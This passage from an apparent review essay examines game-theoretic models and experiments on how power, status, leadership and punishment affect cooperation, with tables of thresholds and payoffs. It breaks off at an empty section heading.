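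Colnaghi and colleagues suggest that power differences help players in the snowdrift game divide the work. But in their model the division lasts only one round, because a weaker player who uses tit-for-tat stops shovelling once he sees that his stronger partner will not. If he kept shovelling, he would earn 0.7 per round instead of nothing, and she would earn 0.5. Neither could do better by changing, whatever the value of w. Their joint gain of 1.2 would be as large as if both shovelled, and it would be divided more equally. This arrangement cannot evolve in the model because none of the eight strategies includes unconditional cooperation. The snowdrift results therefore probably understate how well unequal partners could do.

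In simulations with 50 players, b = 1 and c = 0.2, average cooperation fell as g rose in both games. The fall was steeper at higher w, presumably because there was more cooperation to lose. Colnaghi and colleagues measure cooperation by how often players enter an encounter with tit-for-tat, not how often they help, so a reciprocator who stops helping after one round with a defector counts as much as one who helps for twenty rounds.

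### When some inequality helps

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, reach a less gloomy conclusion by letting players differ in several ways at once. Their players repeat a public goods game. In each round, every player receives an endowment e and decides what fraction to contribute. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity r, and the players share the total equally.

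They prove that if any strategy can sustain full contributions in equilibrium, then so can Grim, which contributes everything until someone fails to and then never contributes again. Grim and tit-for-tat have the same threshold in the donation game, so a cleverer strategy could not keep Colnaghi and colleagues' unequal partners both giving in full at a lower w. For two players, the first player's condition is:

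w × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2)e₁

The left side is what she stands to lose from the next round if her partner stops contributing. The right side is what she saves now by contributing nothing. The second player's condition is the same with the numbers swapped.

A productive player resembles the powerful partner in the donation game because her contribution is worth more to others. But here she also gets half of it back, which lowers her net cost. With equal endowments, the less productive player is therefore more tempted to defect. Giving him a smaller endowment reduces what he can save by defecting and gives his partner more to withhold if he does.

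Hauser and colleagues tested the theory with 436 people recruited online. They played in pairs for at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round after the 20th and each later round. Each pair had 100 tokens per round between them. The required w in the table comes from the condition above, and the surplus is how far the pair's payoffs exceeded their endowments.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | w needed for full contributions | Share contributed | Surplus |
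|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none suffices | 45.5% | 23.1% |

The two treatments that require the highest w also had the lowest contributions. In both, the richer player gains little or nothing from full cooperation. With unequal endowments and equal productivities, it raises her payoff from 75 to 80 tokens, while her partner's rises from 25 to 80. When the richer player is also less productive, it leaves her with 72.5 tokens, fewer than the 75 she started with. The same obstacle stops the powerful partner at g = 0.6.

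People in the misaligned treatment also seemed to disagree about what was fair. The richer players contributed 39.7% of their endowments and the poorer ones 62.9%. In 12.4% of rounds both gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had but only a third of the richer player's endowment.

Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus because the more productive player had more to contribute. Players contributed about the same share as they did with equal endowments and unequal productivities. The lower threshold may not have mattered, since for most of the game players could expect many more rounds. The poorer players lost little, earning 70.8 tokens per round compared with about 72 when endowments were equal.

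In theory, inequality can also make full cooperation possible. Hauser and colleagues give an example with three players whose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. At w = 0.3, full cooperation is impossible with equal endowments but possible if the most productive player gets 80% of the total, the second gets 20% and the third gets nothing. Everyone gains, including the third player, who still receives a third of the public good. However, too much inequality always prevents cooperation, because the other players cannot threaten to withhold enough from a player who owns nearly everything.

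If players differ in how much they benefit from the public good, the one who benefits least is the most likely to defect, and a smaller endowment can again remove the temptation. But it can also leave that player worse off. In another of Hauser and colleagues' examples, one of three players gets only 10% of the benefits. Taking away this player's endowment helps make full cooperation possible, but leaves the player with 0.15, less than half of the 0.33 each would keep if endowments were equal and nobody cooperated.

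### Which assumptions carry the result

The argument that power destroys reciprocity depends on what each partner pays and receives. A player does better by reciprocating than by always defecting if:

w > what she pays per round / what she receives per round

Colnaghi and colleagues assume that the total benefit is fixed, that both partners bear the same cost, and that partners cannot compensate each other or choose whom they play with. A larger power gap therefore lowers one partner's benefit but not her cost, and nothing makes up the difference. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes, with g = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4. The figures are calculations from the rule, not published results.

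| Change to the model | w the powerful partner needs | w the weaker partner needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Total not fixed: the weaker partner's help is worth 1, as among equals | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Unequal costs: she pays 0.2 and he pays 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Side payment: he adds 0.3 to his help each round | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smaller favours: she gives 60% as much, at 60% of the cost | 0.48 | 0.44 |

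The fixed total matters because it makes the weaker partner's help shrink as the powerful partner's help grows, and it is this shrinking that harms cooperation. If she could do more for him than an equal could, while he did as much for her as before, her threshold would stay at 0.4 however powerful she became.

Equal costs are just as important. If each partner's cost were proportional to the benefit they receive, the power gap would make no difference. Equal costs may be realistic in some relationships and not in others. A day's ploughing may cost a landowner with idle oxen almost nothing, but a specialist who helps a beginner may give up a valuable hour.

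A side payment from the tenant to the landowner, such as eggs on top of a day's labour, also removes most of the effect. The payment shouldn't be too large, though, because the tenant can withhold it too. A payment of 0.5 would give the partners equal gains, but the tenant would then need w to be above 0.6, so a payment of 0.3 sustains cooperation more easily.

Smaller favours have a similar effect to Hauser and colleagues' smaller endowments, because they let the partner who gains least also give least. But smaller favours are less efficient than side payments, because the partner whose help is worth most now gives less of it, which lowers the pair's joint gain per round from 1.2 to 0.76.

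The powerful partner could instead help in only some of the rounds, which tit-for-tat does not allow because it answers every defection with another. People sometimes accept such terms. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports an experiment with an unequal repeated game in which one player could commit to cooperating part of the time. The commitment induced more cooperation when the other player could see the committed rate than when it was hidden, provided that the rate was above 75% in one version of the game and above 50% in another.

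Allowing partner choice could help some pairs and hurt others, so the result does not depend on its absence in the same way. Powerful players might choose one another. If every player gave what their power allowed, two powerful partners at g = 0.5 would need w above only 0.27, but the weaker players left over would need w above 0.8. Better outside options can also let powerful players demand more. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) shows with a model and an experiment that extortionate strategies, which exploit cooperators, readily emerge once players differ in strategic power.

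The argument also assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, and experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), 54 students played 40 rounds with a fixed partner. In one game, both players earned 12 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection, 18 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In a second game, all payoffs were two thirds as large. In a third, one player had the larger payoffs and the other the smaller ones. People cooperated 59% of the time in the first game and 70% in the second, but only 39% in the unequal one.

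Colnaghi and colleagues cite this result in support of their model, but their mechanism cannot explain it. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by two thirds does not change the conditions under which reciprocity is worthwhile, so tit-for-tat resists constant defection in all three games if w exceeds 0.5 for both players. Something else must have lowered cooperation, and a likely cause is that people compared their earnings with their partner's. After a round of mutual cooperation, the worse-paid player alone defected nine times, and the better-paid player alone defected twice. This is weak evidence on its own, because each game had only nine pairs and most of these defections came from a few of them.

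In the unequal game, both players could have averaged 9 per round if the worse-paid one had defected every fourth round and the other had always cooperated, but no pair discovered this. One pair settled into taking turns to defect and earned 9 and 6, less than the 12 and 8 from steady cooperation. In other experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review, players who could send messages often found patterns in which the better-paid player tolerated regular defection.

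An older experiment in the same review gives more direct evidence that comparison is the cause. In 1974, Talley varied whether players knew each other's payoffs, in games where one player's payoffs were either the same as the other's or three times as large. Knowing each other's payoffs raised cooperation between players with equal payoffs and lowered it between players with unequal ones.

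## Status as a signal of who will lead

Reciprocity works only if partners are likely to meet again. People who form a group for a single task are not, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. In *Status Organizes Cooperation* (*American Journal of Sociology*, 2018), Noah Mark argues that status could help such groups. In his model, members can signal that they are willing to lead before anyone contributes, and cooperators contribute only if a leader emerges.

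The leader in this model bears the same cost as her followers and gets the same share of the benefit. Her only advantage is that other cooperators respond to her signal.

*Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action* (2012) had already proposed that existing hierarchies help groups produce larger public goods by coordinating how much members contribute and when. Mark asks the harder question of how people who respond to status in this way could survive competition from free riders.

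### How the signal works

Each of the n members of a group starts with c, which she can keep or contribute. A contribution turns c into b, which all n members share equally, so a contributor gets back b/n from her own contribution. This is the public goods game with multiplication factor r = b/c, and it is a dilemma if r lies between 1 and n.

Mark's model has two strategies. A status cooperator signals "I will lead" with probability 1/n, so a group of only status cooperators has one volunteer on average. If exactly one member signals, she becomes the leader and all status cooperators contribute. If nobody signals, nobody contributes. If several signal, the group tries again. A defector never signals or contributes.

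The signal helps because a group with more status cooperators is more likely to have a leader. A status cooperator grouped with defectors contributes only when she herself volunteers, which happens a tenth of the time in a group of ten, but with other status cooperators she contributes more than half the time. Her help therefore goes disproportionately to other cooperators, even though groups form at random.

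### A mistake in the formula

*A Theoretical Analysis of How Multiple Leadership and Flattened Status Structures Affect Cooperation* (Lee, Chang and Chiang, 2025) extends the model and finds that Mark's formula overstates how often a leader emerges. The formula treats the chance of at least one volunteer as the chance of exactly one leader.

Mark's formula overstates how often a pair of status cooperators ends up with a leader. Each signals with probability 1/2, so exactly one volunteers half the time, neither a quarter of the time and both a quarter of the time. The formula counts the cases with one or two volunteers as producing a leader, which gives 3/4. But when both volunteer they have to start again, and the next attempt may produce no volunteer. Since one volunteer is twice as likely as none, the pair ends up with a leader 2/3 of the time.

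For a group of n with k status cooperators, the two versions are:

Mark's formula: 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

corrected formula: k/(n + k − 1)

The corrected formula is a simplified form of the one Lee and colleagues derive. Mark's formula would be right under a slightly different rule, in which rival volunteers settle the matter among themselves, for example by drawing lots.

Suppose now that nearly everyone is a status cooperator. When two of them meet, each ends up with b if a leader emerges and with c otherwise. A rare defector keeps c and also receives b/2 whenever her partner volunteers, which is half the time, so she earns c + b/4. By Mark's formula, status cooperators do better than the defector if:

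(3/4)b + (1/4)c > c + b/4, or b/c > 1.5

With the corrected probability, the condition becomes:

(2/3)b + (1/3)c > c + b/4, or b/c > 1.6

The mistake makes cooperation look slightly easier than it is, but the result still holds. Without signals, a pair would cooperate only if b/c exceeded 2, where contributing gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

### When several people lead

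Lee and colleagues also drop the rule that a group with several volunteers must try again. All volunteers now become leaders, and the others are less willing to follow because it is less clear who is in charge.

To measure how clear a hierarchy is, they adapt a statistic for networks. It starts from each member's reach, the fraction of the other members she can influence directly or through others. The statistic is the average amount by which the other members fall short of the one with the greatest reach. If x leaders each influence all n − x followers and followers influence nobody, a leader's reach is (n − x)/(n − 1). Each of the n − x followers falls short by that amount and the other leaders do not fall short at all, which gives:

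clarity = ((n − x)/(n − 1))²

The clarity is 1 when there is one leader and 0 when everyone leads. Lee and colleagues also set it to 0 when nobody leads. Each status cooperator, whether leader or follower, contributes with a probability equal to the clarity. In a group of ten, this probability is 0.79 with two leaders, 0.60 with three and 0.31 with five.

Two leaders do far more harm in a small group. In a group of three they lower the probability to 0.25, and in a pair they lower it to 0, since nobody is left to follow. Two status cooperators therefore contribute only when exactly one volunteers, half the time. The condition for holding out against defectors becomes:

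(1/2)b + (1/2)c > c + b/4, or b/c > 2

This eliminates Mark's result for pairs, because contributing itself gives a player a net benefit once b/c exceeds 2. A status cooperator also contributes half the time when she meets a defector, so her signal no longer directs help towards other cooperators.

The clarity formula takes its square from the network statistic, not from evidence about how people respond to rival leaders. *When Two is Too Many and Not Enough* gives some reason to doubt that each extra leader makes matters steadily worse. It compares 13 NASA crews with historical data on the Roman Empire and finds that leadership by one person or by three or more tends to persist, while leadership by two is unstable. But stable leadership doesn't guarantee willing followers, since three leaders could share power for years while everyone else does as little as possible.

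### Larger groups

The same comparison works for any group size. In a population of status cooperators, each gains b − c whenever a leader emerges. A lone defector gains (n − 1)b/n whenever the other n − 1 members find a leader without her. The minimum b/c is n[1 − (1 − 1/n)^n] by Mark's formula and 2n²/(3n − 1) by the corrected one. These are the values, along with those for the model with several leaders, calculated from its payoff equations:

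| Group size | Mark's formula | Corrected formula | Several leaders allowed | No signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.70 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.90 | 7.08 | 10 |
| 20 | 12.83 | 13.56 | 13.38 | 20 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 100 |

In large groups, status lowers the required b/c by about a third in all three versions, but the requirement still grows in proportion to group size. In a group of a hundred, status could help only if each contribution were worth more than 60 times its cost, which is conceivable for a shared idea but not for an hour of digging. This matches Mark's finding that the range of costs at which status cooperation is stable shrinks towards zero as groups grow.

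In a 2020 draft, Lee and colleagues concluded that cooperation was more robust with several leaders than Mark had predicted, though they noted that this conflicted with their own reasoning. The table does not support the claim, since allowing several leaders raises the requirement above Mark's at every group size. In the published version, they concluded instead that groups with several leaders can sustain cooperation, but less effectively than groups with one.

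The earlier claim has some support when the model is compared with the corrected formula. In groups of 15 or more, allowing several leaders makes cooperation slightly easier to sustain than starting again does. Two leaders among a hundred people barely reduce clarity, whereas a new attempt may leave the group with no leader.

### Rare and common cooperators

In all three versions, status cooperators do poorly when they are rare. A status cooperator who meets only defectors sometimes volunteers and contributes alone. She then loses c − b/n, so in any true dilemma she earns less than the defectors do. Mark finds that status cooperators can still invade a population of defectors if players meet their own type often enough, and Lee and colleagues also find that such assortment matters considerably when groups have several leaders.

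The payoffs determine how much assortment status cooperators need. Suppose the first member of each group is drawn at random, and each later member is the same type as the first with probability q and is otherwise drawn at random. In pairs with b/c at 1.5, status cooperators can invade if q exceeds 0.25 by Mark's formula or 0.27 by the corrected one. If two leaders are possible, the threshold rises to 0.33, the same as for unconditional cooperators. In groups of five with b/c at 3, unconditional cooperators need a q of 0.29, while status cooperators need about 0.20 whether or not several people can lead. Status makes it easier for cooperation to start, but cooperators still need some assortment.

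In groups of ten with random mixing and several leaders allowed, the b/c that status cooperators need to outperform defectors first falls and then rises as status cooperators become more common. It is 10 when they are very rare, 6.4 when they are half the population, and 7.1 when they are nearly all of it. At a b/c of 6.8, the population would settle at about 84% status cooperators and the rest defectors.

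Rivalry between leaders explains only part of this rise, since Mark's formula, which allows no rival leaders, gives a similar though smaller one, from 6.2 to 6.5. If most members are already prepared to lead, the group will probably find a leader without any particular one of them, so a defector loses little by staying silent.

Even in a population made up entirely of status cooperators, the corrected formula gives a group of ten only a 53% chance of finding a leader, so its members get about half of what they could gain by always contributing.

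### Volunteers who are too eager

Since groups without a leader waste their opportunities, status cooperators would seem to do better by volunteering more often. Mark fixes the rate of volunteering at 1/n. If it could evolve, a rare status cooperator who volunteered more often than her peers would be in a led group more often, and she would contribute no more as a leader than as a follower.

The trouble is that eager volunteers also lead when their partner is a defector. Suppose that everyone in a population of pairs volunteers with probability y and that pairs with two volunteers try again. Two status cooperators then find a leader with probability 2y/(1 + y), but a defector's partner volunteers with probability y. Status cooperators hold out against defectors only if:

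b/c > 4/(3 − y)

At y = 1/2 this is the familiar 1.6. If b/c is 1.8, selection among status cooperators favours ever higher y, and defectors can invade once y passes 0.78. The signal protects cooperators only while they are somewhat reluctant to lead, but each gains by being less reluctant than the others. This result follows from the corrected formula and would change if leading cost more than following. The extra cost would discourage volunteers, possibly too many of them.

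### A leader who does not contribute

Defectors in Mark's model never contribute and never signal that they will. A hypothetical false leader would signal exactly as often as a status cooperator but never contribute.

Nobody can tell her from a status cooperator before the contributions are in, so her group finds a leader just as often as if she were one. Whenever it does, the others contribute and she keeps c. All she gives up is b/n, her own share of the contribution she did not make. She therefore earns more than a status cooperator in the same position by:

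chance of a leader × (c − b/n)

This is positive whenever b/c is below n, so false leaders can invade in every true dilemma. They keep their advantage however common they become.

Take a pair with b = 1.8 and c = 1, and use the corrected formula. When nearly everyone is a status cooperator, the three types earn:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Status cooperator | 1.53 |
| Defector | 1.45 |
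| False leader | 1.60 |

Status cooperators can keep out defectors who do not signal, but not those who do. As these false leaders spread, the average payoff falls towards 1, what each player would earn if nobody contributed. Players still signal, but their signals no longer predict who will cooperate.

Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after a thought experiment in which altruists recognise one another by their green beards. The arrangement fails once someone has the beard without the altruism. False leaders exploit status cooperators just as ordinary defectors exploit unconditional cooperators, except that status cooperators actually play only when a leader emerges. In random groups, status does not protect them from false leaders.

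### Keeping false leaders out

Making leaders contribute first, where everyone can see it, as in the model of Henrich and colleagues, would stop a false leader from profiting when she leads, but not when she follows. She could still volunteer as often as before, contribute when she leads, and keep her money when someone else leads. In a pair of status cooperators, each leads half the time, so such a cheat would retain half of the false leader's advantage. In a group of ten, she would have to contribute only one time in ten and would retain 90% of it.

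People might instead see through a false leader and refuse to contribute. If they do so with probability u, status cooperators can keep her out when:

u > (c − b/n)/(b − b/n)

For the pair above, spotting 11% of false leaders would be enough. At a b/c of 1.6, it would need to spot 25%. People who know one another's habits could probably do this. But people who can recognise cheats this well don't need status to cooperate. Unconditional cooperators with the same ability could keep out ordinary defectors under the same condition, and they would contribute every time rather than two thirds of the time.

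Repeating the game raises the same difficulty. Suppose the pair stays together with probability w after each round, and nobody contributes again once someone has cheated. Status cooperators then have no reason to become false leaders if w is at least 0.16. But partners who contribute in every round have no reason to cheat if w is at least 0.11. They have more to lose, because cooperation is worth 0.8 per round to each of them, compared with an average of 0.53 for status cooperators.

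Charging everyone the same fee to signal would not help, since a false leader would still save c − b/n compared with a status cooperator. The charge has to fall more heavily on those who do not intend to contribute. In practice this usually means penalties after the fact, which require someone willing and able to impose them.

In each case, most of the improvement comes from the remedy rather than the status signal. The signal may still be useful in a real group, which may need someone to decide what to do and when to start. The model leaves these problems out because its members know exactly what contributing means.

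### A milder dilemma

*Can status evolve to organize cooperation?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, also disputes Mark's main result. It argues that several of his modelling assumptions favour cooperation, and that relaxing them prevents cooperative status behaviour from evolving. But it finds his basic insight still holds in a less difficult kind of social dilemma.

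The stag hunt, a standard example of a milder dilemma, shows how this could work. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, in which case each gets b. A hunter who goes out alone catches nothing and loses c. Staying at home guarantees c, which is less than b. The best reply to a partner who hunts is therefore to hunt, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

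A hunter who falsely signals that she will lead now harms herself. If she stays at home, her partner goes out alone, and she gets c instead of b because catching a stag takes both of them. The signal is credible because both hunters want to hunt the stag and each only needs to know whether the other will too.

Status also makes it easier for stag hunting to get started here. With b/c at 3, hunters who always go out can invade a population that stays at home if q, the rate at which they meet their own kind, is above 0.33. Status cooperators need a q of only 0.27, because they risk hunting alone half as often when they meet someone who stays at home. Once hunting is common, though, status lowers earnings. A population that always hunts earns 3 per person, while status cooperators earn 2.33 because they stay at home a third of the time for lack of a leader.

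They could also get stuck there, because someone who signals like the others but always hunts would hunt alone whenever no leader emerged, and would earn only 2. To do better, both hunters would have to stop waiting for a leader at the same time.

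## Rank as authority to punish

Penalties can make free riding unprofitable, but imposing them takes effort and may provoke revenge. The whole group benefits when a free rider starts to contribute, so each member would rather leave the punishing to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which those who contribute but never punish free ride on those who do both.

Rank can solve the problem of who punishes free riders by giving one member more to gain from it. Suppose that punishing a free rider lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and restores a contribution worth 3 to a group of ten. With equal shares, each member gains only 0.3 from the restored contribution, so nobody punishes, although the group would gain 2.5 overall. A leader who receives a fifth of the output gains 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 lost, and so does better by punishing even if nobody helps. High-ranked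 members also had a larger stake in Gavrilets and Fortunato's contests between groups, but the larger stake only made them work harder themselves.

### A paid leader

In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) ask when people would accept a leader who watches them, punishes free riders and takes part of what they produce. Groups of n members repeat a public goods game with continuation probability w, and each contribution costs c and produces b for the group to share.

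Leaderless groups can contain three types of members. Reluctant cooperators contribute only after someone has punished them. Pure cooperators always contribute but never punish. Mutual monitors contribute, check on every other member in each round and punish those who don't contribute. Hooper and colleagues mostly use b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Checking on one member lowers a monitor's payoff by 0.05, and punishing one lowers it by 0.15. With these values, their formula implies that monitors can spread when rare among reluctant cooperators in groups of up to 13, but not in larger groups, where checking on everyone lowers their payoff too much.

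Monitors cannot take over, because pure cooperators get the same benefits without the burden of monitoring. As monitors become rarer, reluctant cooperators return. All three types coexist in fairly small groups. In larger groups, pure cooperators disappear and monitors become rarer until most members defect.

In a group with a leader, one additional person does all the monitoring and punishing, and takes a fraction t of the output as a tax. If m is the cost of monitoring one member and everyone contributes, the payoffs per round are:

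leader: n(tb − m)

other member: (1 − t)b − c

Both are better off than in a group where nobody contributes if t is between m/b and 1 − c/b, which is 2.5% to 50% here. These limits do not depend on group size. Members choose the candidate who asks for the lowest tax, and this competition drives t down until the leader earns no more than anyone else. These are the results for the same values, calculated from the model's formulas:

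| Members besides the leader | Tax | Payoff per round with a leader | Payoff per round if everyone monitors everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.94 | −3.95 |

A group of three does better without a leader, but a group of ten does better with one. The last column exaggerates the difference, because a hundred people do not need a hundred monitors. But Hooper and colleagues report similar results when the total cost of monitoring in leaderless groups grows only in proportion to group size.

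Whale hunting offers some support for the idea that people accept leaders because they punish free riders. In Lamalera, Indonesia, a manager oversees sperm whale hunts by crews of eight to twelve, but people in the same community fish with hooks and nets without a manager. The Inuit of northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales in crews under a chief. Leadership was weaker among the Mackenzie Inuit, who drove smaller belugas from one-man kayaks, with each hunter keeping what he harpooned. But whaling leaders also coordinated the work and divided the catch, so people may have accepted them for those reasons instead.

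Leaders can take more than the competitive tax if they are hard to replace, if they can monitor with less effort than their rivals, or if members have learned skills that are useful only under their current leader.

A weakness of the model is its assumption that leaders always monitor. If most members would contribute anyway, a leader could collect the tax without monitoring. By the model's formulas, a leader who takes 6.8% in a group of ten gains from monitoring only if at least 46% of the members are reluctant cooperators. At the 3% tax in a group of a hundred, she would do better not to monitor even if every member were reluctant. At a tax of 50%, monitoring would be worthwhile with only 6% reluctant members. Competition lowers the tax, which leaves leaders with little stake in whether others contribute. Members might therefore do better to pay more than the lowest bidder asks, or to dismiss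 leaders who do not monitor.

### Punishers who cheat

Permission to cheat can take the place of a tax. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán studied this arrangement in a 2011 paper, "Power and Corruption". Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, describe the model and extend it. Players meet in pairs for a prisoner's dilemma, and some of them punish partners who defect. An ordinary defector loses p when a partner punishes her, while a punisher who defects loses q. With the payoffs from the later paper's simulations and a cost of 0.2 for punishing, each strategy in the original game earns:

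| Strategy | Meets cooperator | Meets defector | Meets honest punisher | Meets corrupt punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 4 | 0 | 4 − p | −p |
| Honest punisher | 2 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt punisher | 4 | −0.2 | 4 − q | −q − 0.2 |

Honest punishers do as well as cooperators only if nobody defects. Otherwise, punishing lowers their payoff and they get nothing in return. Corrupt punishers lose the same amount by punishing but make up for it by exploiting cooperators.

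Once corrupt punishers are established, they can keep ordinary defectors out if p > q + 0.2. When two corrupt punishers meet, each pays 0.2 to punish the other and loses q, whereas a defector in the same position would lose p. If q + 0.2 is less than 1, corrupt punishers also replace all the cooperators. If it is more than 1, the two coexist. With p at 5, the equilibria are:

| Fine for corrupt punishers, q | Share of corrupt punishers | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
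|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | −0.70 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 20% | −0.40 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3.8 | 40% | 60% | 0.80 |

Everyone would earn 0 if all defected and 2 if all cooperated, so corruption improves on general defection only when the punishers' privilege is fairly small. Some privilege must remain, however, because ordinary defectors can invade once q reaches 4.8.

At a mixed equilibrium, cooperators and corrupt punishers earn the same on average, since corrupt punishers lose to one another much of what they take from cooperators. The arrangement is still unfair, because an ordinary player loses 5 for an offence that loses a punisher a smaller amount, q, of perhaps 2.8. At q = 2.8, players earn a quarter of what they would if everyone cooperated.

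Similarly, in the wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, most punishers are queens and workers that themselves defect. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* quotes Pete Richerson, who studies the evolution of cooperation, as saying that permission to defect in effect compensates punishers for their services. The article compares the arrangement to a neighbourhood that pays the mafia for protection from rival gangs.

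Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that policy could use corruption to a society's advantage. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin object that corruption in human societies is associated with more crime and less trust. They add a small payment, 0.01 in their simulations, from each cooperator to any punisher she meets. This payment could represent the respect that people give to those who confront wrongdoers. With it, a population of honest punishers is stable if p and q are both greater than 2, which is the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Everyone in that population earns 2. In simulations that began near full corruption, up to 80% of runs ended with honest punishers, most often when the two fines were about equal. Runs that began near universal cooperation without punishment ended in defection or corruption.

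A payment of 0.01 can make up for a cost of 0.2 only because honest punishers rarely have anyone to punish. Under these payoffs, they earn more than cooperators who never punish as long as defectors make up less than about 5% of the population. If people often defected by mistake, a payment this small would not be enough.

### When leaving is costly

Neither of these models allows a group to grow because it is well led. In Powers and Lehmann (2014), *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, groups do grow this way. Their leaders coordinate work such as building irrigation canals and keep a gradually increasing share of the surplus, but they do not punish.

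The simulated population lives on 50 patches of land, each initially supporting about 20 people. Some people prefer to follow a leader and others prefer to have none. In each generation a group may produce a surplus, but larger groups are less likely to. A group of n people with a leader succeeds with probability exp(−0.01n), which is 67% for 40 people and 45% for 80. The probability falls faster with size in leaderless groups. If it fell five times as fast, for example, a leaderless group of 40 would succeed only 14% of the time.

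The leader uses her share of the surplus to have more children, and the rest lets the group support more people. Followers' children leave if the leader took more than they will tolerate, but some die on the way to another patch.

Followers could gain even under a leader who kept a large part of the surplus, because groups with leaders produced a surplus more often than leaderless groups did. In one simulation, leaderless groups levelled off at about 40 people, and groups grew to about 80 as the preference for leaders spread. This growth also made it hard to return to leaderless groups, because large groups with leaders left little space and food for people on the same patch who didn't want a leader. When a surplus could add only a few people to a group, hierarchy spread but then collapsed.

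How much leaders took depended mainly on how dangerous it was for followers to leave. When leaving was safe, followers evolved to leave greedy leaders, and leaders evolved to share. When leaving was dangerous, followers who stayed had more surviving descendants than those who left, so tolerance of greedy leaders increased and leaders took more.

Powers and Lehmann call this voluntary, in the sense that people who accept a greedy leader outcompete those who do not. However, followers do not necessarily end up better off than their leaderless ancestors, because the lasting effect of the surplus is a larger population. Once that population stops growing, people have one surviving child each on average. Leaders have more than that, so followers must have fewer, whereas everyone in a stable leaderless population averages one.

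The historical evidence fits the prediction about leaving. Early states arose more readily in Peru's narrow valleys, where farmers had few places to go, than in the Amazon basin, which had plenty of land. Deserts similarly confined farmers in ancient Egypt. But a conqueror would also find trapped farmers easy to tax, so these cases cannot show that hierarchy began with willing followers.

### Unequal fines in the laboratory

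Hooper and colleagues assume that free riders contribute once someone has punished them severely enough. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether punishment is more likely to have this effect when the punisher is powerful. They had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. After each round, players could pay 1 unit to fine their partner. Weak players could impose a fine of 1 unit, and strong players a fine of 4. Everyone played one game with an equal partner and one with an unequal partner.

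The follow-up *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) raised the strong players' fine to 6 and let people choose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds.

| Player and partner | Rounds with cooperation, 2015 | Median cooperation level, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 70% | 2.51 |
| Weak with strong | 77% | 3.32 |
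| Strong with weak | 78% | 3.24 |
| Strong with strong | 84% | 3.85 |

Being punished did not make people more cooperative in the next round in either experiment, and it sometimes provoked them to retaliate. Weak players also sat out more rounds when their partner was strong. But both weak and strong players cooperated most with strong partners, so Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment may promote cooperation even if punishment itself does not.

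In the first experiment, strong players with weak partners cooperated more often than weak players with weak partners, although both risked the same small fine. Fear of fines therefore cannot fully explain why players cooperated. The strong players were probably reciprocating the cooperation of their weak partners, who may have cooperated because they risked a large fine.

The size and frequency of the fines may explain why punishment had so little effect in the second experiment. A weak player who cooperated for one second less than a strong partner gained 2 units compared with matching her. Strong players punished about 41% of weak partners who cooperated less than they did and 6% of those who matched them. At 6 units per fine, cooperating less raised the expected loss by about 2.1 units, so cooperating for one second less earned about as much as matching. Even after a fine, the weak player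 earned more than the strong one. If he chose 2 seconds and she chose 3, they earned 8 and 2 units, and her punishment reduced this to 2 and 1.

Punishment may work better in groups, where refusing to cooperate with a free rider also hurts everyone else. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied a public goods game in which some players could punish more effectively than others. Groups with unequal power cooperated as much as groups with equal power and the same average effectiveness. Strong players contributed about as much as the rest, punished more and earned more. This suggests that concentrating power neither helps nor harms cooperation by itself, though no player was assigned the role of leader. Players did not know who had punished them, so they could not single out that person for retaliation.

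The review *Punishment* points out that even in group experiments where punishment seems to work, people who contribute more after a fine may be responding to higher contributions from the rest of the group rather than to the fine.

### Orders against a truce

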